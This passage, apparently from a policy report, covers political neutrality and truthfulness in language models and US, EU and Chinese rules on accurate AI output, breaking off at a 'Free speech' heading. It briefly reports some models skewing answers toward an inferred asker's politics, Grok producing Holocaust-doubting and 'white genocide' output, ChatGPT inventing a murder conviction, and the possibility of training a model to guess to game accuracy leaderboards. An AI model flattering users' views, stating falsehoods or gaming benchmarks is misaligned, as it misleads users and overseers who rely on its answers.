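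*The political spectrum has no neutral point.* Moderate views are political views too, so a model that always took the middle position would favour moderates. A model can be even-handed without taking a middle position, for example by writing an equally good essay for each side. Someone still has to choose which sides to compare, and a test built around the two main US parties provides little evidence of how a model treats socialists or libertarians.

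An evaluator can judge whether a model applied the same rule to both sides, even if the effects of its answer are unequal. Doing nothing favours the stronger side. If a model declines to discuss a minority's legal rights, for example, people who already know theirs lose less. But that effect doesn't show that the model was biased, just as a referee who lets a match flow may help the stronger team without being biased.

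An evaluator can check a model for neutrality by observing how it treats two matching requests. The consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden, so there is good reason not to define neutrality by either.

The leanings of training data and human raters don't rule out even-handedness in a language model, any more than errors in training data rule out accuracy. Because models choose words partly at random, one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer, just as a usually accurate model sometimes gets things wrong. Evaluators deal with inaccuracy by measuring how often it occurs, and they could treat bias the same way.

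The argument works against perfect neutrality, especially neutrality of effect, but it does much less damage to the narrower aim of equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
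| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | A bare fact, such as current school spending, can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone alike | Personal advice suffers |
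| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leanings | It can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | The models contradict each other |

These approximations conflict. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models moved to the right when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican. This shift meets the standard of reflective neutrality but fails that of uniform neutrality, and OpenAI's evaluation penalises a model for amplifying a user's slant. Diversity across models does not guarantee balance for any one person either. Grok's and GPT's midterm picks roughly cancel out, but someone who consults only one of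 them gets one party's candidates nearly every time.

None of the eight methods requires the answer to be true. Reasonable pluralism comes closest, because a view that depends on a plain falsehood is arguably not reasonable, but Fisher and colleagues note that the method can lead to false balance.

### When the facts favour one side

Anthropic's published aims for Claude include being factually accurate on every topic and offering multiple perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The three grading criteria make no exception for settled questions. Given a pair of prompts, one for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and one for an essay arguing that they do not, a model that wrote only the accurate essay would lose marks for refusing the other and probably for uneven treatment.

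The model could also write both essays as exercises and add a note to one that its central claim is false. The responses would then differ for a good reason. An evaluator can avoid penalising this difference by keeping settled factual claims out of the pairs and testing them separately against reference answers.

It is not always easy to decide which questions call for several viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a decision tree to pick the right kind of answer for each question. They give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example that a tree might handle badly. The question is politically contested, so a rule based on controversy would call for several viewpoints. A rule based on evidence would call for a plain yes, because the scientific consensus is that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet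 offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. That is a disagreement about values, so it does not show that Claude said anything false.

Accurate correction can also look like bias. Suppose an evaluator collects 50 factual claims from each of two parties, and 20 of party A's are false but only 10 of party B's. A model that corrects every false claim will correct party A twice as often. To correct both parties equally often, it would have to make at least ten errors, by leaving false claims from party A uncorrected or rejecting true claims from party B.

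A better test of equal treatment is whether the model corrects the same share of each party's false claims and accepts the same share of their true ones. If it corrects 10 of party A's 20 false claims and all 10 of party B's, the number of corrections is equal, but the model is far more lenient with party A. Comparing shares also reduces the effect of how the claims were chosen. An evaluator who picked more false claims from party A would get more corrections for party A, but not necessarily a higher rate.

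A true answer doesn't need correcting just because it helps one party. The answer is yes to both "Did US inflation pass 9% under Biden?" and "Did US unemployment pass 14% under Trump?" The pandemic contributed to both, so if a model adds an explanation about it to only one answer, the answers may favour one party even if the explanation is true.

### One score or two

One argument for scoring truthfulness and even-handedness together is that a one-sided selection of true figures about the economy can leave a reader with a belief as mistaken as a falsehood would have produced. Most people cannot tell whether an answer misled them through a wrong number or a missing one, and either gives them reason to trust the chatbot less. Accuracy also does little good if half the public ignores a model because they think it favors the other party. And if developers are rewarded only for avoiding false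 statements, they have no reason to fix a slant that comes from which true statements the model includes.

Even-handedness matters, but that doesn't mean it belongs in the same score as accuracy. Suppose one model scores 95% for accuracy and 70% for even-handedness, and another scores 70% and 95%. Their averages are identical, but a hospital should prefer the more accurate model, while a teacher who wants practice speeches for a debating club might reasonably choose the other. With a combined score, a developer could also make up for a model's wrong answers by spreading its errors more evenly between the sides, or gain points by softening a true statement that annoys one party.

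Even-handedness and truthfulness also change for different reasons. If a party drops its opposition to a policy, a model may need to describe the debate differently to remain even-handed, even though the evidence about the policy has not changed. US purchasing rules also list "ideological neutrality" separately from truth-seeking.

Even when truthfulness and even-handedness are scored separately, the selective use of facts falls under both. An evaluator can partly address this by listing in advance the facts that a fair answer must include, for example in a comparison of two presidents' economic records, and checking whether the model omits any. Choosing these facts requires judgement about what matters, so it would help if people from both parties agreed on the list before anyone saw the answers.

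## Laws and contracts that require truthful or accurate output

US federal purchasing rules also keep truthfulness and neutrality apart. President Trump set out a principle for each in Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Federal agencies may buy only large language models developed in accordance with both. The order covers what the government buys and leaves the private market alone. (A separate order, 14365, led to the FTC's proposal on deception.)

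### The truth-seeking principle

Under the first principle, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The requirement covers factual questions, where truthfulness has its usual meaning, but not jokes or stories. It also covers analysis, such as an official's question about whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, where the truthful answer is an accurate account of the disagreement. The principle makes no allowance for error, so no existing model fully complies with its wording. Even Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on AA-Omniscience, answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

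Models must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Historical accuracy is truthfulness about the past. Scientific inquiry is a process, so an evaluator can't observe it in a single answer but can check whether the answer reflects the research. The order does not define objectivity.

Finally, models must acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This duty depends on the state of the evidence, not on what the model has learned. If a birthday is on record but the model never learned it, reliable information exists, so the duty doesn't clearly require the model to say "I don't know" (though inventing a date would still break the duty to be truthful). The duty to acknowledge uncertainty doesn't require calibration either, since a vague "some experts disagree" acknowledges uncertainty as much as "about 60%" does.

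The word "reliable" is the hardest to apply. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism now conflicts with large studies. If an agency treats the page as reliable, the reliable information is contradictory, and a model should express doubt about whether vaccines cause autism. Otherwise, the model should say that they don't. The order does not specify who decides, so in practice the agency buying the model will, and that agency may be part of the same health department that oversees the CDC.

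The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosing a slant, for example by publishing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but disclosure does not excuse a falsehood under the first principle.

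The ban on building in judgements also depends on the developer's intent, which is easier to establish than a model's because companies keep training instructions and emails. But an unintended political lean, like the one Fulay and colleagues found in models trained on plain facts, would arguably not violate the ban.

### The order's examples of failure

Trump gives three examples of what the order is meant to prevent, and only one is a factual error:

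| Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| A model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images | Factual error, if the user wanted a historical picture |
| A model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races | Unequal treatment, with no false statement |
| A model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse | A moral judgement, which most people would reject but no evidence could refute |

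The order's best example is a factual error from image generation, which fits rather badly with its central definition of a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses.

The order's description of DEI also combines questions of truth with other concerns. It includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which is a matter of truth, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists have tested for unconscious bias for decades and disagree about how well the tests predict behaviour. A model that reported this research accurately would satisfy the first principle, yet an official could object to it under the second. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the White House AI adviser David Sacks had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

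### What the budget office requires

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put both principles into new contracts. This memorandum, M-26-04, repeats the principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

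- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies must also set up their own process for staff to report violations. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible.

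Depending on how it plans to use a model, an agency can also request an account of what the developer did to make outputs factual, the results of political-bias tests such as paired prompts, and the system prompts that guide the model when information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". The order mentions only incomplete and contradictory information. The added condition, information subject to interpretation, comes closer to covering disputed words such as "recession".

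Vought also suggests benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". The comparison is sensible because a model should answer a question about the unemployment rate directly but explain the competing definitions when asked about a recession. However, the memorandum doesn't define a good answer to an ambiguous question. If one vendor gave full marks for explaining the ambiguity and another for choosing the most common reading, an agency could not compare their scores.

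The memorandum also does not set a metric or a minimum score for truthfulness. GPT-5-thinking-mini got more SimpleQA questions wrong than right, but it could meet the minimum requirements with the same four kinds of document as a model that got 95% right. In *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the policy as imposing transparency requirements.

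The requirements still have legal force. Vought tells agencies to designate the relevant ones as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to decommission the model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a requirement material to payment can also owe the government triple damages, so a false model card could cost a vendor more than a false answer from the model.

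The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies have applied the principles

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, includes a ready-made contract clause. The clause defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". A contractor can comply even if some outputs are false, provided it uses reasonably designed processes, warns users where the system is less reliable, and fixes "repeated or systemic" inaccuracy when the government reports it.

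This is more realistic than requiring every answer to be true. It also relies on better evidence, because a pattern of errors shows more about a model than one mistake does. But the clause's definition leaves out the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. A warning attached to a doubtful answer is more useful than a general warning in a manual that the system is weak on recent events.

The department also tells its officers to specify "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations. It gives no numbers, which is reasonable for a rule that covers many kinds of system, as long as someone sets suitable thresholds for each contract.

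The clause requires stricter neutrality than the order does. By default, a system must not systematically disfavour any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. If this rule is taken literally, a system that always rejects the claim that vaccines cause autism disfavours a viewpoint, so the duty to be neutral could conflict with the duty to be accurate.

A contractor that breaks the clause gets time to correct the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination. The clause does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the national laboratories. The department says that applying the policy to research and development is complicated.

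The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, went through several versions. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), copied both principles almost in full but left out the exception for disclosed judgements. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and differs considerably, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes:

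| | First draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" in designing, training and configuring the model |
| Factual prompts | The system must be truthful and prioritise historical accuracy | The model should respond to such prompts and prioritise accuracy |
| Partisan judgements | The contractor must not intentionally encode them | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
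| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs for breaches of the principles | The contractor's liability is capped at 25% of the affected order |

The contractor's main duty no longer includes the word "truthful". The government may still test for truthfulness, and a contractor has seven days to report a change that materially worsens it. The contractor must also acknowledge uncertainty, but awkward wording makes it unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet that requirement. The government can suspend a model at any time, so it does not need to prove a falsehood to stop using it. The exact wording matters more when the government ends a contract for cause and money is owed.

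The clause covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, but not a contractor's purely internal use of one, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so a formal rulemaking with public comments will follow.

The first draft would have let GSA keep its test questions and methods secret. Keeping the questions secret is useful because it stops developers from training a model on the answers. Secrecy is harder to defend for the scoring rules, because a model cannot adjust how cautiously it answers to fit rules that are hidden, and a contractor cannot tell whether it failed on facts or on ideology.

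The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates that its buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. In another directive, the Pentagon gave its chief digital and AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. Part of the difficulty is defining objectivity, since a single score would have to combine factual errors with uneven treatment.

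### Grok and enforcement

The first public dispute over compliance concerned Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In October 2025, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies objected in a letter that GSA had made Grok available to all federal agencies (Public Citizen, 2025). The group argued that Grok's behaviour contradicted the order, and repeated this in another letter in February 2026 (Public Citizen, 2026).

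Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, gives some of the coalition's examples: Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and output that cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Holocaust output is clearly inaccurate, because extensive records support the death toll of about six million Jews. The South African claim includes a disputed word, but it is also false as a description of events, because there is no evidence of a campaign to destroy the country's white population.

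Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had imposed none and was expanding its use of Grok. No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract under the order since then.

One possible legal explanation is that xAI signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before Vought issued the memorandum, and agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Outsiders also cannot see how the government's version of Grok differs from the public one, so they cannot establish that the two give the same answers. But the order's vague wording is a poor excuse here, because even a narrow definition of truthfulness would rule out a false account of the Holocaust.

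### The case for the rules and the case against

The best argument for the US rules is that a buyer may specify what it wants. An agency that uses a model to summarise reports or answer the public needs correct facts, and it can reasonably ask a vendor how the model was tested. Trump argued in the order that building ideological aims into models can make them less accurate. At the signing, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The accuracy argument applies equally to models with other slants, and the memorandum's neutral wording would let an agency apply it to them.

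Some critics think the rules give officials too much power. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations argued that GSA's June draft invoked historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity without explaining how to implement or measure them. That would have let the government write tests that suited its politics and fail models it disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four organisations, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the final clause still left some room to compel vendors, though much less than the draft.

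Hickok, by contrast, worries that the rules will change too little. Vendors choose how much detail to put in their model cards, run their own evaluations and receive many of the complaints about their own products. She would prefer independent tests and public reports of problems. Both criticisms stem from the lack of an agreed measure of truthfulness, which lets officials find a reason to punish a vendor if they want to, or accept its paperwork if they would rather overlook a failure.

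Contractors object that they often resell or build on models they do not control. One industry coalition wrote that such contractors cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This objection is stronger against a guarantee than against a duty to make reasonable efforts, because contractors could still disclose test results and switch models if one did badly.

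Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. This overstates a real problem. Models do very well on factual questions when they can search the web, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were mostly sensible. No model can be guaranteed to answer every question truthfully, but a contract can set a maximum error rate on a specified set of questions, as contracts for other imperfect products do.

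### Accuracy in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a narrower duty on organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate, given what they use it for. This duty covers false statements about identifiable living people, but not about subjects such as vaccines or the economy.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. A more serious complaint followed in Norway in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was invented, but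 it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The truth is easy to establish in these cases because the person concerned knows the answer and can usually prove it. Correcting the error is harder than correcting a database entry, because a model has no single entry for a birthday and may produce a different date next time. Training the model to abstain would prevent many such errors.

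A disclaimer is probably not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability helps avoid misunderstandings but does not satisfy the principle. The GDPR protects the person described in the output, who gains little from a warning shown to someone else. The Energy Department's clause, by contrast, includes documented limitations in its definition of truth-seeking.

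The EU's AI Act uses "accuracy" in a more statistical sense. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general minimum, so a provider has to justify its level as appropriate for the system's purpose.

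Declaring which metric was used is as important as declaring the score. Suppose a hiring tool has to identify the 10 qualified people among 100 applicants. If it rejects everybody, it is useless, but its accuracy is 90% because it is right about the 90 unqualified applicants. A buyer who knows the metric can spot this and ask what share of the qualified applicants the tool finds.

A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't make companies declare how often their chatbots state falsehoods. The article was due to apply to hiring and similar uses from August 2026. An amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

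### China's retreat from "true and accurate"

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". This would have made every hallucination a violation, as would the first sentence of Trump's truth-seeking principle. The final rules, in force since August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures, based on the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. The draft also required providers to guarantee the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data, whereas the final rules require measures to improve both.

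GSA also dropped the requirement that the system be truthful, though this was a smaller change because its first draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Regulators in very different political systems thus moved away from a standard that no model could fully meet.

The Chinese rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines state power or national unity. A chatbot that accurately described the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably break these rules. When a law requires both accuracy and political conformity, providers have good reason to give up some accuracy to avoid being punished for political content.

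### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that EU law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly in particular sectors. They proposed a general duty for companies that provide language models.

They focus on what they call careless speech, which is plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single instance may do little harm, but they argue that many small errors could gradually degrade science, education and shared knowledge. Careless speech is a broader category than the negligent falsehoods of Evans and colleagues, because an answer can be careless without containing a false statement, for example by omitting important doubts.

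Wachter and colleagues draw on the duties of universities, archives and libraries, and on a German case about Google's autocomplete function. When users typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for such suggestions if it failed to act once it knew they violated somebody's rights. The case shows that a company can be responsible for words its software generates automatically. However, it involved an identifiable victim who complained, and nobody in particular has a reason to complain about a slightly wrong summary of a scientific paper, the kind of harm that most concerns Wachter and colleagues.

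A general duty would also require someone to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues want companies to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes, which would be better than leaving the decision to the companies alone. But EPIC and its allies' objection to GSA's draft applies here too, because a government could use a vague duty to favour its own views. Elections do not remove this risk, since an elected government changed the CDC's page on vaccines and autism.

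Constitutional protection of speech would be a further obstacle to the duty in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military honours, and rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection simply because it is false. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a chatbot's output. The government has more freedom to set terms for what it buys than to regulate what others publish.

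Heavy penalties could also make models less useful. If a company were penalized far more for errors than for refusals, it would do best to have its models decline all but the safest questions. A patient, for example, would then get no answer to many questions that the model could have answered correctly, unless the law also counted unnecessary refusals as failures.

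## The US proposal to treat steering away from accuracy as deception

A company can break consumer law by misleading customers about a product, even if no law requires the product to be good. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal applies this idea to AI without creating a general duty to tell the truth. The FTC would treat it as deception if a company led users to expect accurate answers while secretly *steering* its model, or designing it to serve an aim other than the one users expect.

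### From executive order to proposal

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". The White House had therefore chosen the conclusion before the FTC wrote the argument. This explains why the FTC's statement about misled consumers gives so much attention to Colorado, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

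The FTC approved a nine-page proposed policy statement 2-0, released it on 1 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 July. The official text is in the Federal Register of 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638). The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. No final version is publicly known as of early December 2026.

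Even a final statement would not be binding law. It would tell companies how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, and BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool. Arnold & Porter note that the past enforcement cases the FTC cites concern misleading claims about what AI products can do. One involved a company's claim that its conversational AI could replace human customer-service staff. The examples of ideological steering are all hypothetical.

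### The FTC's argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies represent, in their advertising and by selling AI as a tool for solving problems, that their systems aim at the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on it.
3. A company that deliberately designs a system to produce worse output for the sake of another aim, and does not tell users, therefore misleads them.
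4. A state law that compels such a design compels deception. Federal law forbids the deception, so it overrides the state law.

Most of the proposal follows the test for deception that the FTC has used since 1984. Under that test, a company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company might also steer a model because of public pressure over politically sensitive answers, or to promote its own policy preferences.

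There are four exceptions:

- **Hallucinations.** Errors caused by technical limits are not deceptive in themselves, though a company may still break the law by misstating how often they occur.
- **Disclosure.** A company may pursue other aims if it tells users clearly and prominently. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the model departs from what users expect.
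- **Unprotected speech.** A company may block content that the First Amendment does not protect.
- **Cybersecurity.** A company may stop its model from helping with cyberattacks.

The proposal exempts hallucinations, so it is much narrower than a duty to be truthful. Under it, a chatbot that gives a false birthday because it lacks the correct date is not deceptive, but one that its developer trained to give a false date would be.

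The line between steering and hallucination is less clear in practice, because developers influence how often a model hallucinates. A company might train its model to guess because guessing raises the model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. Users would then get more false answers, and few of them would know about the leaderboard. This fits the FTC's general description of steering fairly well, although the FTC's examples concern politics and state law.

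### What companies promise and what users believe

Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the FTC departs from its own rules on implied claims. Under those rules, an advertisement makes an implied claim only if the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself or outside evidence shows that consumers understand the advertisement that way. The FTC instead derives one promise for the whole industry from different companies' marketing. Sayyed also considers many of the slogans, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", to be *puffery*, the legal term for boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

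The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers say and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

However, some marketing is more specific. The FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In a case against one company, the FTC could survey that company's customers to find out what they take "accurate" to mean. Even the State Attorneys General (2026) who oppose the proposal agree that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law may hold companies to them. Sayyed's objection therefore seriously weakens a case based on a promise attributed to the whole industry, but it is much less damaging to a case based on one company's own advertisements.

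As evidence that consumers rely on AI, the FTC cites a figure that they accept its outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. PPC Land traces the figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic research. It doesn't show what people believe about a company's aims. People may not check a film recommendation because a bad film does little harm, and they may trust an answer while still assuming that the company wants to avoid offending people.

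Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by CyberScoop, doubt that the FTC could prove deception when most language models already carry disclosures. But the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users no reason to suspect that the company introduced some of them on purpose.

### What counts as a worse answer

Critics of the proposal object that companies have no unaltered model to distort. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that nobody can turn a pre-trained model into a useful assistant without making choices about its behaviour. ZwillGen similarly argues that developers build accuracy into a model rather than suppressing accuracy it had by default.

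This is correct, and it makes "suppression of accuracy" a misleading name. But the FTC's argument doesn't depend on there being an untouched model. An investigator could compare two versions of the same model, one with the disputed training and one without, on questions with known answers. If accuracy on one topic fell from 95% to 80%, and the developer's emails showed that this was the goal, the developer would have made the product worse on purpose. Under the FTC's argument, advertising that product as accurate would be deceptive.

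The objection that most tasks have no external standard for the "best" output is harder to answer. The FTC's test is whether the company deliberately built in "a worse output in service of another objective", but reasonable people disagree about which summary, piece of advice or list of influential Americans is worse. The three groups go further and argue that accuracy makes no sense as a description of everything a language model does. They compare the model to a search engine, which has no single correct list of results. This goes too far if it means that nobody can measure a model's accuracy, since benchmarks do so for factual questions, but those questions are only part of what people ask chatbots.

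Developers have to balance different aims on factual questions too. ZwillGen notes that they must decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. GPT-5-mini answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini but also gave far fewer wrong answers, so either could be called the worse model. Sycophancy raises a similar problem. Training a model to contradict users when they are wrong makes its answers more accurate, but the developer could be accused of overriding what users want.

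The FTC could reply that it would act only where an answer is plainly worse, such as a false answer to a factual question. That would make the standard workable but exclude much of what the Trump administration calls ideological bias, including moral judgements such as the one about misgendering that Trump cited in the purchasing order.

### Does reducing bias reduce accuracy?

The FTC warns that a company might suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'". The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to address bias as making AI systems less accurate.

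The critics have good examples. ZwillGen describes early facial-recognition systems that developers had trained mostly on white men's faces. They worked well for white men but worse for women and people with darker skin, and better training data made them more accurate for these groups. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* cites a health-care algorithm that, according to a 2019 study, allocated less money to Black patients. It relied on data about how often people had sought early care, which was a poor guide to how ill they were. Correcting such a system makes it better at finding the patients who need help.

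But accuracy and equal outcomes can also conflict. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 80 would repay a loan, and in the second, 60 would. A lender that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those 140 people. If it had to approve 70 from each group, it would reject at least ten people in the first group who would have repaid and approve at least ten in the second who would not. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to at most 90%.

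When a real predictor makes more mistakes about one group, fixing them can both improve accuracy and reduce the gap between groups. The effect of reducing bias on accuracy therefore depends on the system and the method, and the FTC would need evidence about each. In their comment, quoted by CyberScoop, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler accept that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but ask the FTC to leave room for preventing discrimination.

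The lending example also shows how far the proposal extends beyond truthfulness. Rejecting someone who would have repaid reflects a bad prediction, but it is not a false statement to the applicant. Deception becomes an issue only if the company misdescribes how the system works.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's original AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a *disparate impact*, meaning a worse effect on one group from a rule or system that looks neutral. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, and on 27 April a federal court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law while the case continued.

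Colorado then replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, weeks before the original was due to start on 30 June, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 14 May, well before the FTC released its proposal. The new law requires disclosures about automated decisions and gives consumers rights when companies use them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Enforcement may begin later, because PPC Land reports that the April court order also covers amending legislation and lasts until the state has finished its rulemaking and the court has ruled.

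Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute. The FTC acknowledges the revision but says the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because an AI company might still be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product. The company could then alter accurate outputs to protect itself.

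Whether this overrides Colorado's law is a separate question. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that the FTC Act neither expressly displaces state laws nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection. The Act could therefore override a state law only if the two conflict, for instance if a company cannot obey both. A state law that required companies to lie to consumers would clearly conflict with the Act.

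Colorado's law is a difficult case because the FTC's exception for disclosure lets companies comply with both laws. A developer can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and tell users prominently that it has done so. Steptoe suggests this route, which greatly weakens the claim that obeying both laws is impossible.

Arnold & Porter outline a better reply for the FTC. Federal law can also override a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if a company could obey both. The FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes hidden distortion more likely. But the law has not taken effect, so there is no record yet of how developers respond.

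A detailed rule would put the FTC in a stronger position than a policy statement would. IAPP's *A view from DC* cites the Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, which banned some aggressive debt-collection tactics that state laws allowed. A federal appeals court upheld it because the FTC had limited the rule's effect on state law to direct conflicts. Trump's order did not ask for such a rule.

The FTC may object to the idea of disparate impact in Colorado's law, not only to secrecy. Free Press reports that in August 2026 the agency announced it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims itself, calling them "unfair discrimination theories". If the FTC does object to the idea, a company that complies with the law and discloses this may still worry that no disclosure will be prominent enough.

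### Free speech

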